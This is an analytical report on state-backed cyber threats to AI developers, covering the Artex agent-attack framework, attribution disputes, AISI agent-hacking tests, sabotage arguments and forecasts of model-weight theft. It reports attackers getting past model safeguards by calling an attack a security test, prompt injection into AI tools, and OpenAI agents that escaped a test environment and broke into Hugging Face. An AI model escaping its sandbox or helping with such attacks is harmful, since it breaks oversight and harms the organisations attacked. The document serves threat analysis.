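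Anthropic's account of what Claude did deserves more trust than its account of who the hackers were, because Anthropic had complete records of the sessions but had to infer the hackers' identity. The account also shows how a familiar measure of capability can fail. The hackers relied mostly on free, widely available tools. Anthropic's later analysis, *attack navigator*, gives the campaign the maximum risk score of 100, even though the group used about as many techniques as medium-risk attackers. The campaign stood out for the software that let Claude link the steps together.

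### Artex

Within a year, anyone could download such software. In July 2026 a Chinese engineer published Artex, a free program for testing a network's defences. The user sets a goal, and AI agents plan and carry out the attack. Artex has no model of its own and can connect to Claude, GPT, DeepSeek and others. The engineer withdrew it in October after hackers abused it, but copies still circulate. The FBI, Microsoft and The New York Times have made separate claims about Artex, which some news reports treat as a single story.

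In its alert of 13 November, the FBI reported that a variety of hackers had used Artex since at least August against industries including technology and semiconductors. Some had gone from picking a target to privileged access in under three hours. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX*, the FBI found that attackers mostly ran it on Chinese models, above all DeepSeek's cheap Flash models, which showed no noticeable safeguards when a user described the job as a security test. The alert does not connect Artex to any break-in at an American government agency.

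The FBI also cites more than 1,600 Artex control panels visible on the internet. Censys, a company that scans the internet, had found 1,465 servers in early November but estimated that they made up about 815 installations and cautioned that some belonged to legitimate researchers, according to Kiến Thức's *Hacker dùng AI miễn phí nhắm vào ngân hàng Đông Nam Á*. Half of the servers were in the United States, but a server's location is weak evidence of where its users are.

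Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) names six groups that used ARTEX to speed up work they already did. They include Salt Typhoon and two North Korean groups, Onyx Sleet and Pearl Sleet, but also Storm-3358, a criminal group. In *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026), Microsoft attributes an attack on customers of ConnectWise, a software supplier, to Storm-0940, which it considers aligned with the Chinese state. The FBI's text, reprinted in Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026), says the attack led to "attempted sign-ins" at more than 2,250 customer organisations, but Infosecurity Magazine reported the attempts as access.

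The most serious claim, which The New York Times reported on 4 December, is also the least documented. According to Inquisitr's *China-linked hackers likely used AI tool Artex to breach CIA and FBI* (2026), American officials told the Times they were "quite confident" that China-affiliated hackers had broken into an unclassified system that the CIA and other agencies use to analyse public information. The Times also reported suspected break-ins at the FBI's National Crime Information Center and the Agriculture Department. Gulf News' *AI-powered cyberattacks suspected in breaches of CIA, FBI, and Agriculture systems* links the AI tool Artex to those two suspected break-ins and treats the CIA breach separately.

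Investigators don't yet know whether the hackers took anything sensitive or only probed the networks, according to India TV News' *CIA, FBI systems allegedly breached by China-linked hackers using AI tool*, and none of the agencies has publicly blamed anyone. China denies involvement. CISA partly supported the story on 30 November, when it said it had responded to "numerous incidents" involving such tools at federal agencies and elsewhere, but it named no victims or country. Microsoft's findings about Storm-0940 also don't show that the same group broke into the government's systems.

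Where counts exist, they suggest that agents try a great many doors and find most of them locked:

| Operation | Organisations targeted | Known break-ins | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 | About 30 | "A handful" | Perhaps one in seven |
| Storm-0940, through ConnectWise | More than 2,250 | At least 162 | 7% |
| Vapor Panda, a Chinese espionage group | More than 200 | At least nine | 4% |

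The last two rows come from iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide*, which credits the break-in counts to the security companies Huntress and CrowdStrike. The counts are minimums, and the figures for Vapor Panda are disputed. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* says CrowdStrike reported about 140 breached targets in 11 days.

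Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen "a marked rise" in AI-driven attacks since September, but it said publicly that the attackers were exploiting no new weaknesses (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). It also considers the tools easy to detect for now. Help Net Security, citing Microsoft's findings, reports that Storm-0940 made more than 151,000 failed sign-in attempts in one password-guessing attack, with a peak of 2,900 a minute. A careful spy would avoid making so many attempts because they are easy to notice.

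### What agents change for AI developers

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured how far an AI agent can get in a cyberattack without human help. Its test simulates an attack on a company network, with 32 steps from first scouting to complete control. AISI estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete them. With a fixed amount of computation, the average number of steps completed rose from 1.7 for a 2024 version of GPT-4o to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. A tenfold increase in computation, which anyone with the money can buy, improved results by up to 59 percent. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in three of ten attempts.

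AISI's network had no defenders watching it and no penalty for setting off alarms. The tests therefore show what an agent can do when nobody responds, which is the situation at many small companies but shouldn't be the situation at OpenAI or Anthropic. But AISI's agents had no help from skilled operators, which a state could provide, and models have improved since April.

For an AI developer, the immediate danger is at the edges of its network. The FBI thinks Artex is especially good at finding neglected systems, such as supplier portals and old services, and at moving from a weak supplier to a stronger customer. The contractors who obtained an Anthropic API key did so through a roughly similar weakness. Agents also create a market for stolen access to AI. Amazon observed an Artex operation that searched for keys to AI models and used the stolen keys to run further searches. Amazon linked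 its Artex findings to several Chinese groups with moderate confidence, according to The Vanguard USA.

If outbound transfer speeds are limited, an agent copying a frontier model's weights may have to avoid detection for days, which current agents are bad at. They are better suited to stealing passwords, source code and documents, which are small enough to copy quickly. In one case Microsoft described, an agent took five minutes to go from searching public code for a secret to stealing data from a cloud vault. The NCSC warns that later tools may be harder to detect.

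None of these accounts identifies a frontier AI developer as a victim, although the unnamed technology companies that GTG-1002 targeted could include one. The accounts also contain little information about the agents that states build and run on their own machines. What is known about the defenders' security is also partly guesswork. According to The Straits Times' *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports*, Anthropic says that RAND made the December 2026 assessment of Anthropic's security without access to its systems.

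### What each government wants

China has the clearest motive to steal from American AI developers. It wants to lead in AI, American export controls limit its access to the best chips, and stolen methods would help it get more out of the chips it has. The campaigns of unauthorised distillation show how much its companies want American models' abilities, though the September advisory alleges only that the government knew about the campaigns. The best evidence on sabotage comes from Volt Typhoon. In February 2024 American agencies said that this Chinese state group had hidden in the networks of power, water and transport operators, where there was little to spy on, so that it could disrupt their services in a crisis. Data centres depend on some of these services.

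People often support the case against China with a figure from CrowdStrike, which reported in June 2026 that China-linked groups made more than 58 percent of state-sponsored intrusions at technology firms. A figure like this can include only intrusions that CrowdStrike learned about and could attribute to a state. "Technology firms" covers far more than AI developers, and an intrusion need not end in a theft. Different detection rates alone could produce the result. Suppose that Chinese groups and all other state groups each made 50 intrusions, and CrowdStrike found 70 percent of the Chinese ones and 50 percent of the rest:

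35 ÷ (35 + 25) = 0.58

The figure could just as easily understate China's share. CrowdStrike sells protection against the groups it names, which gives it a reason to stress the threat from states, though less obviously a reason to blame one state over another. It also has few customers in China, so it would see little of any American spying there. The figure is reasonable evidence that Chinese spies are the most active that Western technology companies face, but it does not show what share of the world's hacking of technology companies is Chinese.

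Russia's most visible motive is the war in Ukraine, and the theft of the drone vision kit fits that motive. Russian intelligence is also patient. In 2020 its hackers slipped malicious code into an update from the software company SolarWinds. Up to 18,000 customers installed the update, but the hackers pursued only about 100 companies and nine US federal agencies. An attack on an AI supplier could work the same way. But Russia has few advanced chips, so a stolen frontier model would be more useful to its spies and soldiers than to its industry.

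North Korea mostly wants money. Even the malware in the poisoned Mastra packages, which AI developers use, targeted cryptocurrency wallets. But in 2024 the United States, Britain and South Korea accused the group that Microsoft calls Onyx Sleet of stealing military and nuclear designs. A group with orders to steal such designs might well take an AI company's secrets if it came across them.

Iran is the only state on this list that has openly attacked cloud data centres. It sent drones against Amazon's during a war, to retaliate and to hurt a supplier of the American military. There is no comparable evidence that Iran is trying to steal frontier models or hold back another country's AI research.

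The best evidence about the United States comes from secret documents leaked by the former contractor Edward Snowden. In March 2014 The New York Times and Der Spiegel reported from these documents that the NSA had broken into the servers of Huawei, China's leading maker of telecommunications equipment. The agency wanted to learn about Huawei's ties to the Chinese military and find ways to spy on the company's customers. The documents predate modern chatbots, but the same reasoning would make a Chinese AI developer with military customers an obvious target. Since 2014, American policy has forbidden stealing trade secrets to give American companies a competitive advantage. It allows spying for national security, and officials of both parties have described AI as a national security issue.

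America's allies spy on technology companies too. Other documents from Snowden describe how Britain's GCHQ hacked Belgacom, a telecommunications company in Belgium, a NATO ally. Press reports also attribute Stuxnet to the United States and Israel. If the reports are right, the two countries sabotaged a rival's strategic technology without declaring war, and China has not publicly been caught doing the same. No public case shows a Western government breaking into a Chinese AI developer, but Western security companies wrote most of the public record and would be unlikely to find one.

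### Would a state sabotage a rival's AI?

The best-known argument that states would attack AI projects to stop them, instead of copying them, comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They reason as follows:

1. A state that was first to build AI far beyond human ability could dominate every other state, or lose control of the AI. Either outcome would threaten its rivals' survival.
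2. Rivals would see the attempt coming, because it needs huge data centres and many employees, all of which they can spy on.
3. They could stop it. They might begin with covert cyberattacks that spoil training and, if those failed, go on to strikes on power plants or data centres.
4. They would accept the risks of doing so, because letting the attempt succeed would be worse.
5. Since every government knows this, none can safely try for dominance.

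Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes relations between the leading AI powers.

Premise 1 depends on how long the leader stays ahead. If others catch up within months, the leader may never be able to dominate them. A few months could be decisive if AI speeds up its own development enough, but nobody knows whether it will.

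Premise 2 is also doubtful. Peter Wildeford, a forecaster who criticised the argument in 2025, points out that AI development has no clear threshold comparable to a missile launch. A data centre training an AI system meant to achieve dominance looks the same in satellite images as one training a better office assistant, and an important new method may not be visible at all. A defender of the argument can answer that spies inside the company would know the difference, and that governments have often deterred one another without agreeing on a threshold.

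Evidence supports part of premise 3. Iran's drone attacks showed that data centres are easy to damage, and Gladstone's study suggests that repairs could take months. But developers save copies of a model throughout training and can resume elsewhere, so sabotage would probably delay a well-funded project without ending it. To keep the project stopped, the attacker would have to strike repeatedly, and its involvement would become harder to deny with each strike.

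History gives premise 4 limited support. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s but decided against it. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007. Governments have used force to stop a weapons programme when the target had little ability to retaliate, but the United States and China could both retaliate strongly. If the two countries doubt each other's willingness to strike, premise 5 fails and the threat deters nobody. The threat might even encourage developers to hide their projects.

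Even if these objections are correct, a government that believed a rival was about to gain a decisive lead would have a strong reason to try cheap, deniable sabotage, such as corrupting a training run. This is an argument about what a rational government would do, and no leaked order, official plan or known operation shows a government preparing to sabotage a rival's frontier AI.

### Reasons to hold back

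Stealing a frontier model may be worth less than its training cost suggests. DeepSeek, which publishes its models' weights, estimates that its V4 model is three to six months behind the leading models. RAND estimates that a leading state-sponsored group would spend a year on an OC4 operation. A government that did so might steal a model that it could match with a free download a few months later. The short lead is less of a problem for a government that is already inside the company and can take each new model on the day it is finished. It is also less of a problem for hacking, where three months could be enough to find flaws before defenders fix them.

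Fear of exposure also restrains spies, though governments rarely punish espionage severely. In December 2026, when a Fox News interviewer asked President Trump about Chinese spying, he replied, "We spy on China, they spy on us," adding that he thought America did it better, according to Gulf News. The practical consequences of exposure would hurt a thief more than punishment. The victim would close the way in, other companies would look for the same traces, and the theft might persuade developers to accept the inconvenience of SL4.

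The risk of retaliation deters sabotage much more than theft. All the major powers already spy on one another, so one more theft changes little. A government that wrecked a rival's data centre would risk similar attacks on its own and might start a war. On this evidence, an attempt to steal from a Western AI developer is likely in any year, but an attempt to disable one is unlikely outside a war or a serious crisis.

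### What silence shows

No public evidence shows that a state has stolen a frontier model's weights. How reassuring this is depends on how likely the public would be to hear of a theft. Suppose that an analyst starts with a 20 percent probability that a theft has happened, that the public would learn of one 30 percent of the time, and that there are no false reports. In 1,000 such cases, there would be 200 thefts. The public would hear of 60 and not of the other 140. It would also hear nothing in the 800 cases without a theft:

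140 ÷ (140 + 800) = 0.15

Hearing nothing lowers the analyst's estimate only from 20 to about 15 percent. Both inputs are assumptions, and the chance of discovery matters a great deal:

| Chance that the public would learn of a theft | Probability of a theft after hearing nothing |
|---|---|
| 10% | 18% |
| 30% | 15% |
| 60% | 9% |
| 90% | 2% |

The upper rows are more realistic if, as many of RAND's experts said, most top-level state attacks stay secret. The lack of a known theft would be stronger evidence against one if each year brought a new chance of discovery. If that chance were 30 percent a year, five years without a discovery would lower the estimate to 4 percent. But discovery probably becomes less likely over time, because companies delete old records and nobody has much reason to investigate the theft of a model that is five years out of date.

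The victim also has to be willing to disclose the attack, and OpenAI chose not to tell the public about the 2023 hack of its employees' forum.

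## Forecasts and how earlier ones turned out

Government agencies forecast state attacks on AI in assessments that use graded words such as "likely", security companies publish outlooks, a few researchers write detailed scenarios, and expert panels and websites produce numerical probabilities. If a victim can keep a theft secret, nobody can be sure whether a forecast of that theft came true.

### What "likely" means

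British intelligence analysts have to choose their words from a fixed scale, which appears in the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025):

| Term | Approximate probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | Up to 5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Realistic possibility | 40–50% |
| Likely or probable | 55–75% |
| Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95% or more |

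The government prefers words because a figure like 55 percent would look more precise than the evidence allows. It discourages analysts from writing that something "might" happen, which sounds like a judgement but doesn't commit them to one. Analysts rate their confidence separately, based on their sources, the rigour of their analysis and how fast the subject is changing.

American agencies use a different scale, on which "unlikely" means 20 to 45 percent. On either scale, a single surprise doesn't prove the analysts wrong, because events with a 30 percent chance should happen three times in ten.

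### What governments and vendors expect

The most specific official forecast is the NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published in May 2025. It covers computer intrusions but not influence operations.

| Forecast to 2027 | NCSC's term |
|---|---|
| AI makes parts of intrusions more effective, so attacks become more frequent and intense | Almost certain |
| Attackers exploit the AI systems that organisations connect to their data and equipment | Almost certain |
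| AI increases the volume and impact of attacks by improving existing methods, not by creating new ones | Highly likely |
| Critical systems become more vulnerable to advanced attackers, if defences lag or stay the same | Realistic possibility |
| Somebody develops fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks | Unlikely |

The U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) published its annual threat assessment, which mainly covers the following year, in March. It expects hackers from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea to "almost certainly" continue their operations, and calls China the most active and persistent threat of the four. That forecast is very safe because all four have been hacking American networks for years. The chapters on AI and cyber threats contain no forecast that a state will steal a frontier model or attack its developer. A commentary in The National Interest (2026) praised the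 analysis of cyber threats but complained that the agencies hedged on specific operations already under way.

The American assessment also barely covers AI-generated disinformation, which was a prominent subject in 2024, according to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026). This is only weak evidence that the threat has shrunk, because the Trump administration had meanwhile closed a State Department office that worked on disinformation.

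The International AI Safety Report 2026, an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, mostly describes existing evidence. In February it found that criminals and state-sponsored groups were using AI in cyberattacks, but that nobody had reported a fully autonomous attack.

Outlooks from security vendors are harder to check. The closest thing to a forecast in eWeek's *CrowdStrike Report Flags China-Linked Espionage Risk to AI IP* (2026) is that AI capabilities are "likely high-value targets" for Chinese hackers. This is reasonable advice for a security team, but it gives no date, probability or specific event, so no outcome could prove it wrong.

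### The theft in AI 2027

The best-known scenario of the theft of model weights comes from *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025. In the story, an American company called OpenBrain builds models that speed up its research. In February 2027, Chinese intelligence uses an insider's access to copy the weights of OpenBrain's latest model, Agent-2, in pieces from many servers at once.

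OpenBrain responds by closing many of its data centres' fast outgoing connections. The weights of its next model, Agent-3, fill about 10 terabytes. Copying that much through a single 10-megabit connection would take three months, so the thieves could no longer steal the weights quickly. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the scenario, rates the protection of weights separately from the protection of algorithmic secrets.

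Some readers objected that a state able to steal Agent-2 would steal its successors too. A defender of the scenario replied that the story has only three main models before OpenBrain's security becomes quite good in December 2027, so two thefts would cover two-thirds of them. The defender added that the story's fast pace leaves time for only a few month-long operations. If progress were slower, a spy service would have time for many more.

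Each detail added to a scenario makes that exact scenario less likely. If a scenario needs five steps and each has an 80 percent chance given the ones before it, the whole scenario has a 33 percent chance. But a state could steal a model in many other ways, so a theft is more likely than this particular scenario.

The date in the scenario has not arrived, but one of its assumptions can already be checked. In early 2026, the fictional company OpenBrain is still working on protection against criminals and insiders, and is a long way from protection against states. OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly rated at or slightly below SL3 in December 2026, which fits that description. These ratings support the assumption that a capable state could steal a leading model, but not the prediction that China will do so in February.

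### Numerical forecasts

Few people have made numerical forecasts about model theft, though these are easier to check than verbal ones. Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, has a question on whether anyone will steal or leak a frontier developer's weights before 2030. The question, *Will the model weights of any AI system developed by a frontier...*, had only six forecasters in December 2024. It covers leaks by employees as well as thefts by states, so a high probability would be weak evidence that espionage is likely.

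OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. In September, 14 forecasters on Metaculus' *Will it be confirmed before 2027 that the "swarm" in the July...* (2026) gave a 7 percent chance that the agents would be confirmed before 2027 to have taken OpenAI's own weights. That question does not involve a state. Metaculus users have also given an 11 percent chance that a cyberattack on AI systems will cause a significant blackout in the United States before 2028.

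On Manifold, people bet play money, and the price of a bet serves as a probability. In May 2026, Manifold's *Will a major AI lab announce that the weights of one of...* stood at 41 percent. It would resolve yes only if Meta, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic disclosed a cyberattack and said it believed the attackers had stolen a proprietary model's weights. The price was easy to move. One automated trader, whose own estimate was 18 percent, moved it from 43 to 40 percent by betting 78 units of play money. A more specific market, Manifold's *Will a Russian actor be publicly attributed with stealing weights from a...*, stood at 50 percent but had only about three traders, too few to make it a useful forecast.

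The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) draws on a regular panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with strong forecasting records. In May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 62 percent chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70 percent, and the median member of the public gave 35 percent. The median expert also gave a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happens, would come by 2031. Multiplying the two expert figures gives about a 15 percent chance of such an event by 2031, but this is a rough estimate because the two medians may come from different people.

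The panel thought that cyberattacks and errors in critical infrastructure were the most common ways this could happen, but it would count whether a state, a criminal or an accident caused it. Panel members also expected deepfakes to help increase losses from cybercrime. The median expert forecast that losses reported to the FBI would rise from nearly $21 billion in 2025 to $46 billion in 2031 if AI progresses slowly, or to $70 billion if it progresses rapidly. No large panel appears to have published a probability that a state will steal a frontier model's weights or use a deepfake to sway an election.

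### The 2024 elections

More than 60 countries held national elections in 2024, and many people expected deepfakes to disrupt them. In January, experts surveyed by the World Economic Forum ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk over the next two years. At a Senate hearing that spring, Brett Holmgren of the State Department said generative AI would lower the barrier for people with fewer resources "to engage in potential election interference", according to Defense One.

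Later counts of deceptive deepfakes in the 2024 elections were far lower than the warnings had suggested. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute found 27 pieces of AI-generated content that went viral during the British, French and European Parliament elections that summer. Meta said AI content made up less than 1 percent of the misinformation that its fact-checkers rated during major elections. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton examined 78 cases of AI use in that year's elections and found no deceptive intent in half of them. One case that alarmed Americans, a call to New Hampshire voters in a cloned voice of President Biden, came from an American political consultant, not a foreign state.

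These counts leave out fakes that nobody recognised or that spread only in private messages, and Meta had an interest in reporting a low figure. But a deepfake that decided a national election would probably have left more evidence, so the strongest warnings overstated the danger in 2024. Holmgren was right that faking became cheaper, but his remark is hard to score because "potential" interference could mean anything from one failed video to a stolen election. The counts are a poor guide to later elections because realistic video has become much easier to make.

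### Forecasts about AI-run attacks

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that survey participants underestimated how well models would do on Cybench, a test of hacking tasks. Some hadn't extended the existing trend. Others expected developers to avoid reporting high scores because these would attract scrutiny.

The NCSC's 2025 forecast that advanced attacks were unlikely to become fully automated is harder to judge. The Chinese-linked group that used Claude that September still had people who chose targets and approved attacks. In July 2026, however, OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and broke into Hugging Face, which no person had chosen as a target. That seems to count as an advanced, fully automated attack, and it came 14 months after the forecast. The NCSC had put the probability of such attacks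 at 25 to 35 percent, so the outcome doesn't prove the estimate wrong. Its statement that skilled attackers "will need to remain in the loop" now looks like an underestimate of AI, even though the agents in this case were part of a test that went wrong.

For deliberate attacks, the answer depends on what "advanced" means. An Artex user can set a goal and let AI agents plan and carry out the rest. But the NCSC found that the attackers behind the recent wave exploited no new weaknesses, so one could call these attacks fully automated but not advanced. The wave also fits the agency's forecast that AI would improve existing methods more than it would create new ones.

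The NCSC was right that attackers would exploit organisations' AI systems. According to eWeek, CrowdStrike found that attackers had injected malicious prompts into legitimate AI tools at more than 90 organisations. The article doesn't link those attacks to a state.

An earlier NCSC forecast was probably right but too vague to score. When the NCSC announced its report *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* in January 2024, it said AI would almost certainly increase the volume and impact of cyberattacks within two years. Losses reported to the FBI roughly doubled between 2022 and 2025, but they include a lot of ordinary fraud, and nobody knows what they would have been without AI.

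Crowds on forecasting platforms correctly gave low probabilities to several dramatic events. Two Metaculus users, dschwarz and will_aldred (2023), asked in *Will an infrastructure disaster costing >$1B in a G20 country be widely...* whether people would widely blame an AI cyberattack for such a disaster before 2025. The crowd gave this a 1 percent chance, and it did not happen. In Metaculus' *Will the weights of the 175B parameter model be made publicly available* (2022), the crowd also gave a 1 percent chance that Meta's OPT-175B model would be leaked or hacked by the start of 2023. It wasn't, but the weights of Meta's next major language model leaked two months after that deadline, so the forecast would have been a poor guide to the security of Meta's models in general.

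The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025) provides the closest test of a forecast about states. The question covered attacks on critical infrastructure in G20 countries before 1 July 2026. The final forecast from 67 participants was 4 percent, and no qualifying attack occurred. This is weak evidence of forecasting skill because the final forecast was the last one before the question closed, when hardly any time was left for an attack. Testing even a forecast made at the start would take many similar questions, since an attack with a true chance of 20 percent would still not occur four times out of five.

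### From one year to three

Forecasters often have to convert a yearly probability into one for a longer period. If a theft has a 10 percent chance each year, the chance of getting through three years without one is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, so

1 − 0.9³ = 0.27

The answer is 27 percent and not 30, because adding the three years together would count cases with more than one theft twice.

This calculation assumes that the yearly chance stays the same, and it may not. If attackers improve faster than defenders and the yearly chance rises from 10 to 20 to 30 percent, the three-year chance is 50 percent. Stronger defences could push it well below 27 percent.

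It also assumes that a year without a theft tells the forecaster nothing about the next. Suppose a forecaster thinks it equally likely that a developer's defences are good enough to stop every attempt or weak enough to give thieves a 20 percent chance each year. The chance in the first year is again 10 percent, but over longer periods the two calculations diverge:

| Period | 10% every year | Even odds of 0% or 20% every year |
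|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 10% | 10% |
| 3 years | 27% | 24% |
| 10 years | 65% | 45% |

In the last column, each year without a reported theft makes it more likely that the defences are good, provided the forecaster would have heard of a theft if one had happened.

### Writing a question that somebody can answer

There may never be a reliable answer to whether a state has stolen a model, so most platforms ask whether somebody will announce or confirm a theft. The answer then depends on the victim's willingness to speak. In the Manifold market on Russia, a developer's denial "weighs heavily against" a positive answer, so an embarrassed victim can influence the result by denying the theft.

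Attribution causes a similar problem. Unnamed officials blamed China-affiliated hackers for the breach of a system used by the CIA, but no agency did so publicly. Reasonable people could disagree about whether the officials' claim is enough to establish who did it.

Loose definitions can also decide whether a forecast is judged correct. Under RAND's criteria, an attack could count as AI-enabled even if AI had only written the phishing emails. The NCSC's forecast period, "to 2027", could end on the first or the last day of that year. One group of Metaculus questions, *Will the estimated training FLOPs of any exfiltrated AI exceed the indicated...*, measures stolen models by the number of calculations used to train them and sets one threshold at "10e26". In programming notation that means 10²⁷, but people often write it when they mean 10²⁶, which is ten times smaller.

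A question that avoids most of these problems could read: *Between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2029, will a G20 government publicly accuse another state of stealing the weights of an unpublished AI model?* It would need these rules:

- The developer is OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Alibaba, DeepSeek or Moonshot, and had not published the model's weights before the theft.
- The accusing government says that the thieves copied a complete set of weights. Distillation and the theft of code or documents do not count.
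- It names the other state and says that the thieves were a government body or a group which that state directed, paid or knowingly sheltered. "Likely" is enough, at any level of confidence. "Based in" the country is not.
- The accusation appears in an indictment, a sanctions notice, an advisory or another official statement. Anonymous remarks to the press do not count.
- The theft may have happened before 2027, and denials do not change the result.
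- If no such statement appears by the deadline, the answer is no.

These rules measure public accusations, which are much rarer than thefts. Suppose that the chance of a theft during the three years is 27 percent, that the public would learn of 30 percent of thefts in time, and that a government would formally blame a state for half of those:

0.27 × 0.30 × 0.50 = 0.04

A forecaster who held all these views should answer 4 percent, even though they believed the chance of a theft was more than 25 percent.
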